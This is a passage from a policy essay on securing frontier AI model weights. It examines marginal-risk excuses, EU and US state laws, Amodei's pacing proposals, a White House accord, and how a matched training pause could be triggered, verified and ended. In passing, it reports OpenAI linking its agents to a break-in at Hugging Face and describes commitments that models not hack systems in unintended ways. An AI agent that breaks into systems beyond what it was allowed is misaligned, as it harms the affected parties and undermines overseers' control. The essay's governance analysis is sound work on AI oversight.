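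Government pressure probably explains part of this. On 16 October China's commerce ministry proposed adding advanced AI technologies to its export control list, citing the risk that hostile groups could use them against critical infrastructure. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) notes that the government has lately used the list for technologies that give China leverage over other countries, so safety may not be the only motive. Moonshot could hardly have retrained a large model in the week or so between the proposal and Moonshot's announcement. It must have begun earlier, either on its own initiative or because it knew the proposal was coming.

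The cuts do not show that Chinese developers would join a general slowdown. Mint's *AI development pace debate grows* reports that senior executives in China's AI industry have generally not supported slowing development for safety, and that a foreign ministry spokesman responded to the American calls by condemning "fearmongering". The Chinese experts quoted by Qi saw both sides of the American debate as attempts to contain China. An American company that paused to persuade Chinese ones to follow would probably meet the same suspicion. However, the companies that made the cuts were willing to give up a particular dangerous skill for their own reasons, which is closer to what the principle requires than halting all progress would be.

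### How marginal-risk reasoning can excuse everyone

The objection leads to marginal-risk reasoning, which Anthropic's policy defines as arguing that the company's own risks are relatively lower given "the risks unavoidably posed by other AI systems". This argument is sometimes correct. For example, securing a model prevents little harm if anyone can download another that is equally good at hacking.

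The argument becomes a problem when several developers use it about one another. In the earlier example, five developers each had a 2 per cent monthly risk of theft, and perfect security at one of them cut the chance of at least one theft within a year only from about 70 per cent to about 62. Each developer can therefore truthfully say that it adds only about eight percentage points. These contributions total about 41 points, so the developers' separate estimates leave out the other 29, although all five could remove the entire 70 by acting together.

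This excuse gets stronger as more developers take the risk. With ten such developers, the chance of at least one theft is about 91 per cent, but each developer adds only about 2.5 percentage points. Every one of them could publish an honest and accurate marginal-risk analysis, and all ten could carry on. A lone developer would not have this excuse, because its marginal risk would be the whole risk, about 21 per cent.

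Standards that depend on what rivals do can also loosen one another. The Indian Express quotes Moonshot's aim "not to release open weights that would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". That frontier moves whenever an American company trains a better hacking model, and Moonshot could then publish something stronger and still meet its aim. OpenAI may lower its safeguards if a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones, provided it first judges that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. So if OpenAI built a better hacking model, Moonshot could publish one nearly as good, and OpenAI could then cite that release to relax its protections.

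Anthropic has widened the exception to its restrictions over time. In 2023, according to GovAI, the company said it might loosen them in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor about to cause a global catastrophe. A year later, the exception applied if a competitor was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. By 2026, the likely behaviour of competitors had become the reason for the whole policy's structure.

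GovAI's reviewers preferred the open change of policy because they thought that keeping the old promise and then using its exception would have given Anthropic an incentive to claim that its marginal risk was small even when it wasn't. But version 3.0 leaves that incentive in place, since Anthropic can still use a marginal-risk analysis to justify going ahead. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve such a decision, and Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if they add little to the risk from other developers, which should make the excuse easier to recognize. The reviewers also worried that other companies, many of which modelled their policies on Anthropic's, would weaken their own commitments without adding anything in return.

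Much depends on the word "unavoidably" in Anthropic's definition. Nobody can recall the weights of GLM-5.3, so a developer may fairly treat the risk from that model as fixed. But another company can still secure its closed model, and may be waiting to see whether others secure theirs first. A developer that counts the risk from such a model as unavoidable assumes that its rivals will not improve their security, and gives them a reason to assume the same about it.

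## Laws and agreements that would bind every developer

If a rule bound every developer, none could excuse its own risk by saying that its rivals would be careless anyway. To enforce restraint, the rule would have to bar developers from training a model until they could protect its weights. The laws passed so far mostly require less. A developer has to describe its security and follow its own description, but it can usually train a model before it can protect the weights.

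| Law | Status in December 2026 | Duty on weight security | Must training wait for security? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Act in force; code voluntary | Adequate protection, against attackers the company names | Under the code, if the company judges the risk unacceptable |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Publish and follow an account of how it secures unreleased weights | Only if the developer's own framework promises it |
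| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Publish and follow a similar framework | Only if the developer's own framework promises it |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 | A similar framework, with a yearly outside audit | Only if the developer's own framework promises it |

### The EU's AI Act and its code

The EU AI Act puts extra duties on providers of models with "systemic risk", which roughly means models capable enough to cause large-scale harm across the EU. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The provider must ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has had the power to fine providers that break them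 since August 2026.

The Act doesn't define "adequate". The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives more detail, and CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes it as a voluntary tool to help companies comply. Meta declined to sign it in 2025. A company that doesn't sign must still obey the Act, but can show its compliance another way.

Signatories to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI must reduce a model's systemic risks to an acceptable level "before any progression", according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025). This covers development as well as release, so a company whose weights were too easy to steal would have to stop training. No other law or agreement in force comes as close to the principle of restraint. But the company writes its own criteria for an acceptable risk and decides whether it has met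 them. It must tell the Commission early on that a model will pass the computing threshold, but the company's full safety and security report is due only before it puts the model on the market, according to the law firm BCLP. The weights may have been exposed to theft for months by then.

Signatories to the code must also name the attackers they intend to stop, including insiders, outsiders who don't work for a state, and any others the company expects. This requirement is close to RAND's SL3, because a company has to plan for attacks by a foreign intelligence service only if it expects them. A leading developer could hardly claim not to expect them, but the code leaves that judgement to the company.

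The code is more specific about insiders. According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, companies must run background checks on employees and contractors who have, or might reasonably get, access to unreleased weights. They must also arrange regular independent reviews of their security. Anthropic signed the code, yet its ASL-3 standard excludes insiders who have standing access to the weights. Anthropic may have set a separate security goal for the EU, but it is unclear how that goal fits with the ASL-3 standard.

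The code's security commitment does not cover a model if anyone can already download a more capable one. Each powerful open-weight release, such as GLM-5.3, can therefore reduce the number of models that signatories must protect.

### State laws in the United States

Congress has passed no equivalent law, so the binding American rules come from the states. California's SB 53 applies its main duties to large frontier developers, defined by computing power and annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish and follow a safety framework. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), the framework must explain, among other things, how the developer will "secure unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer", whether the threat comes from inside or outside the company.

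The law sets no minimum level of security, so a developer that honestly described weak protection and then kept to its description would comply. Developers must review their safeguards when they decide to release a model or use it extensively inside the company, and must publish a report on a new model by the time they release it. The law doesn't require either step before a training run, which is when the principle of restraint would apply.

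SB 53 could still make a pause enforceable if a developer promised in its framework to stop training when its security fell short, because the state could then fine it for continuing. The office of Senator Wiener, who sponsored the bill, said that it "codifies these voluntary commitments" to create a level playing field. But a developer can put its strongest promises in a different document. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic wrote a compliance framework for SB 53 separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework to meet legal requirements. A developer may also change its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

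California requires a developer to report the theft of a frontier model's weights only if the theft results in death or injury. If a foreign state secretly copied a model and nobody had yet been hurt, the developer would not have to report it under this rule, even though the principle is most concerned with this kind of theft. By contrast, the EU code requires developers to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days, according to BCLP.

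New York's RAISE Act is similar. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 but objected that it was too vague, and the legislature then brought it closer to California's law, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains. Large developers will have to "implement, publish, and adhere to" their frameworks, according to Davis Polk (2026). The state's Department of Financial Services will enforce the law and has broad authority to write further rules. It might use this to set a minimum standard for weight security, but it hasn't yet. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

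Illinois went further in checking compliance. Its SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in early July 2026, requires developers to hire an independent third party to audit their compliance each year. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) calls it the first state law to do so. An auditor could discover that a company had promised encryption or restricted access and not delivered it. But the audit tests only compliance, so if a company's framework contains no promise to pause, the auditor has no such promise to check.

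Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three states have in effect created a national standard, because frontier developers operate in all of them. This is probably right, but their shared standard is for disclosure.

In 2024 California's legislature passed much stricter rules in the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, known as SB 1047, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. It would have required a developer to have three things in place "before beginning to initially train a covered model": a written safety and security protocol, the ability to shut the model down fully, and reasonable protection against unauthorised access. That protection had to suit the model's risks and take account of sophisticated attackers. These duties were close to the strict version of the principle, although a developer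 and a court might have disagreed about what was reasonable.

### The open letter and Amodei's three steps

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI linked its agents to the break-in at Hugging Face, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". Willison (2026) counted 1,324 signatures a few days later, including those of Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The signatories asked the US government to support international work on the technology and rules "needed to deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development. They wanted these tools in case a slowdown ever became necessary (Nolan, 2026), but did not yet ask anyone to slow down.

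Amodei did ask for that in his September essay. He proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trains its models.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress".
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

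Anthropic immediately committed to the first step, giving evaluators employee-like access. Amodei compared them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks, and called admitting them the key step in making any promise about pace verifiable. OpenAI's Sam Altman said he agreed about pacing and that his company would admit such evaluators too. Elon Musk replied that "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* correctly notes that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the whole plan. OpenAI's commitment would reveal what the company is doing but doesn't oblige it to slow down.

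The plan also differs from the principle of restraint in what it would slow. Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training", and he was mainly concerned about AI systems that improve themselves or attack targets they were not told to attack. A company could follow all three steps and still train a model that a foreign state could steal, unless the common standards covered weight security.

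In his second essay, on 30 November, Amodei outlined a law that would come closer, which Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* summarises in detail. Frontier companies would have to assess their alignment, monitoring and security whenever they began to train a new frontier model, and regulators could block a training run that posed an unacceptable risk. An expert agency would set capability thresholds, and a developer could not train or deploy a model beyond them without matching improvements in safety. Amodei proposed no values for the thresholds. The law would amount to the strict version of the principle if the agency set a required level of weight security for each threshold. If the agency considered only how models behave, each company would still decide for itself how well to guard against theft.

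Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that some AI safety experts think the proposal would fail to stop the most dangerous advances. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for people to control. If everyone obeyed the ban, no such model would exist to steal, but the ban wouldn't protect dangerous models that people can still control. Any of these bills would need the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

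### The White House accord

President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The companies committed to four layers of checks: internal controls, an internal team to test those controls, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of the accord's text.

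The controls apply "during training and deployment", which is earlier than most of the state duties, but they concern what models can do and whether models behave as intended. The companies committed to containment by agreeing to make sure that their models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". None of the four layers covers theft of the weights. The companies agreed to make sure that any problem an auditor found was fixed, but they did not agree to stop training because of it.

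The accord is voluntary. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that it creates no new regulatory requirements, though Trump called it morally binding. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that it names no common auditor or testing method, so two companies could pass very different audits. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". That slightly understates the role of the outside auditors, but an accord that encourages companies to press ahead is unlikely to make any of them wait for better security. It may be more useful as a starting point, since the signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards and accepted that it might later make sense to turn the steps into law.

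### What a matched pause needs

None of these instruments creates a matched pause, in which rival developers all hold back at the same time. A matched pause would require developers to agree on what triggers it, how each can verify that the others have stopped, and when they may start again.

The trigger for a pause could be a date or a capability threshold. A date is easy to understand and stops everyone at once, but it may come before anyone has a dangerous model or after several companies do. A capability threshold fits the principle better, but it stops the leader first and lets the others continue until they reach it too. If the leader is three months ahead and the pause lasts a year, its nearest rival will have caught up long before the pause ends. The leader therefore has a reason to argue that its model hasn't reached the threshold, so someone else should measure the model's capabilities.

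Embedded evaluators could help here. Six METR researchers have had employee-like access at Anthropic since mid-October, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*. In November, METR reported that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*. A number like that, measured the same way at every company, could serve as a shared trigger.

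Evaluators could also confirm that a run had stopped and tell rivals that the company was keeping to the pause, without revealing its methods. They would have to watch more than the main cluster, because a company could call a training run an experiment or spread RL over machines that it normally uses to serve customers. They might also supply information that Anthropic needs for its existing promises to delay, which depend partly on how well its competitors protect their models.

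How good the checking must be depends on the penalty. Let v be the chance that evaluators catch a developer that secretly keeps training, G the months of lead it gains if they don't, and F the months it loses if they do. On average, cheating gains it

(1 − v)G − vF

months, so it has no reason to cheat if v is at least G/(G + F). Suppose that cheating through a pause gains three months. If a regulator would then shut down the cheater's training for nine months, a 25 per cent chance of detection is enough. If the only penalty is embarrassment that costs the company about a month, the chance has to be 75 per cent. A voluntary agreement therefore needs much better inspection than a law with serious penalties.

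The rule for when training can restart matters most for security. Everyone could restart on a fixed date, but the new protections may not be ready by then. Everyone could instead wait for the slowest developer, which would keep the capability away from the company easiest to rob but let one careless company hold up the rest. Or each developer could restart once an outside inspector confirms that it has reached the agreed level of security. Companies would then compete to finish their security work, because whoever finished first could resume training first. This seems the best rule if theft is the concern, though it needs inspectors who can judge whether the security would stop the expected attackers.

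Anthropic's current delay lacks a standard that other developers could apply. Amodei wrote that the company "will extend the delay if we are not satisfied" with its safety and security progress by January, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks*. The test is Anthropic's own satisfaction, so a rival that wanted to match the pause would not know what progress would be enough to end it.

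### Antitrust, enforcement and outsiders

American antitrust law could make it illegal for AI developers to agree to pause together. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* (2026) warns that, under the Sherman Act, courts might treat such a deal as an agreement among competitors to restrict output or slow innovation. An existing statute that covers some joint research would only partly protect the companies. The paper also mentions directors' duties to shareholders, which matter more to Anthropic now that it is a listed company.

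Companies can avoid some of the antitrust risk by acting separately. OpenAI publicly matched Anthropic's pledge on evaluators, and each company can carry out its pledge whatever the other does. A pause is harder to arrange that way, because each company would stop only on condition that the others do. The best solution is for governments to require the pause, or for Congress to write an antitrust exemption. If a statute required companies to stop, they wouldn't need an agreement with their competitors. Amodei conceded in September that some forms of coordination would need government support.

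*Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, published in *The American Conservative*, makes a broader version of the complaint, arguing that heavy regulation would stifle new companies and protect large ones like Anthropic. Amodei's proposed law would apply only to frontier companies, so a small start-up would not have to comply until it caught up. A capability threshold also hurts the leader more than its followers. Still, a start-up that did reach the frontier might be unable to afford SL4 security, and a rule strict enough to stop foreign spies would give incumbents some protection.

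The article also questions the evaluators' independence. It reports that METR is partly funded by Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Anthropic has also hired the consultancy Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years. METR says it takes no money from AI companies, and it publicly rejected Anthropic's argument about automated research, so it doesn't seem to take direction from the company. But rivals relying on an evaluation of Anthropic would reasonably want an evaluator that Anthropic had neither chosen nor paid.

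Enforcement is weak almost everywhere. New York's maximum fine of $1 million is about half of one per cent of what Anthropic reportedly pays Accenture in a year. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) doubts that the industry should regulate itself at all and notes that Amodei's company was winning the race he wanted to slow. Amodei more or less agrees about self-regulation, writing that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". A regulator that could block a training run would deter developers much more than any existing fine, because they would lose months of progress.

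Developers outside the agreement limit how long a pause can last. Amodei thinks the leading American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of the major Chinese ones. Since SL4 might take much longer than that to build, an American pause would need either Chinese participation or security programmes that were nearly complete when it began. Amodei also favours tighter controls on chips, and he welcomed the White House's plan for a hotline with China to report AI incidents, though a hotline falls far short of letting the two countries inspect each other's data centres.

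State laws also leave out some domestic developers. RAISE covers only models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*, and better methods let developers reach a given capability with less computing. The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) acknowledges that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose a catastrophic risk and need further legislation. A threshold based on capability would stay relevant longer, but it would be harder to apply to a company that nobody is inspecting.

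### Security that governments could supply

A law that made training wait for security would become a permanent ban if companies could not build the security. This could happen at SL5, the top level of RAND's scale, because its technical demands probably exceed what a private company can meet alone. One reason for governments to help companies meet them is therefore to keep the restraint temporary.

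Governments can vet a developer's staff, simulate attacks by a state, warn the developer that a particular spy agency is targeting it, and arrest people. Without this help, a company has to defend itself against a foreign intelligence service that has all of these capabilities.

Developers also have reason to spend too little on preventing theft, because they bear only part of the harm when a dangerous model is stolen. Suppose, for illustration, that better security cuts the chance of theft by 24 percentage points, and that a theft would cost the developer $10 billion and everyone else $100 billion. The security is then worth up to $2.4 billion to the developer but $26.4 billion to society. If it costs $10 billion, no company acting in its own interest will buy it, even though the benefit to society exceeds the cost. A government could pay the difference, or make the security a condition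 of training and leave companies to pay for it.

The American government has accepted some of this in principle. *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), an entry in the AI policy database AGORA, lists cybersecurity and national security assessments among the plan's priorities, along with removing regulations. The plan also called for high-security data centres for the military and intelligence agencies. Helping a private company guard a model it is still training would be a larger commitment.

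An agency that vets a company's staff and watches its networks gains a great deal of power over the company, and could use security as a pretext to control who may use a model. The June 2026 order that barred foreign nationals from Fable 5 also covered Anthropic's own employees, which suggests how blunt the government's measures can be. A government that wanted the most powerful models for itself might also press a developer to train sooner once the security was in place. It would therefore be better for one agency to provide the security and another to decide whether it is good enough for training to begin.
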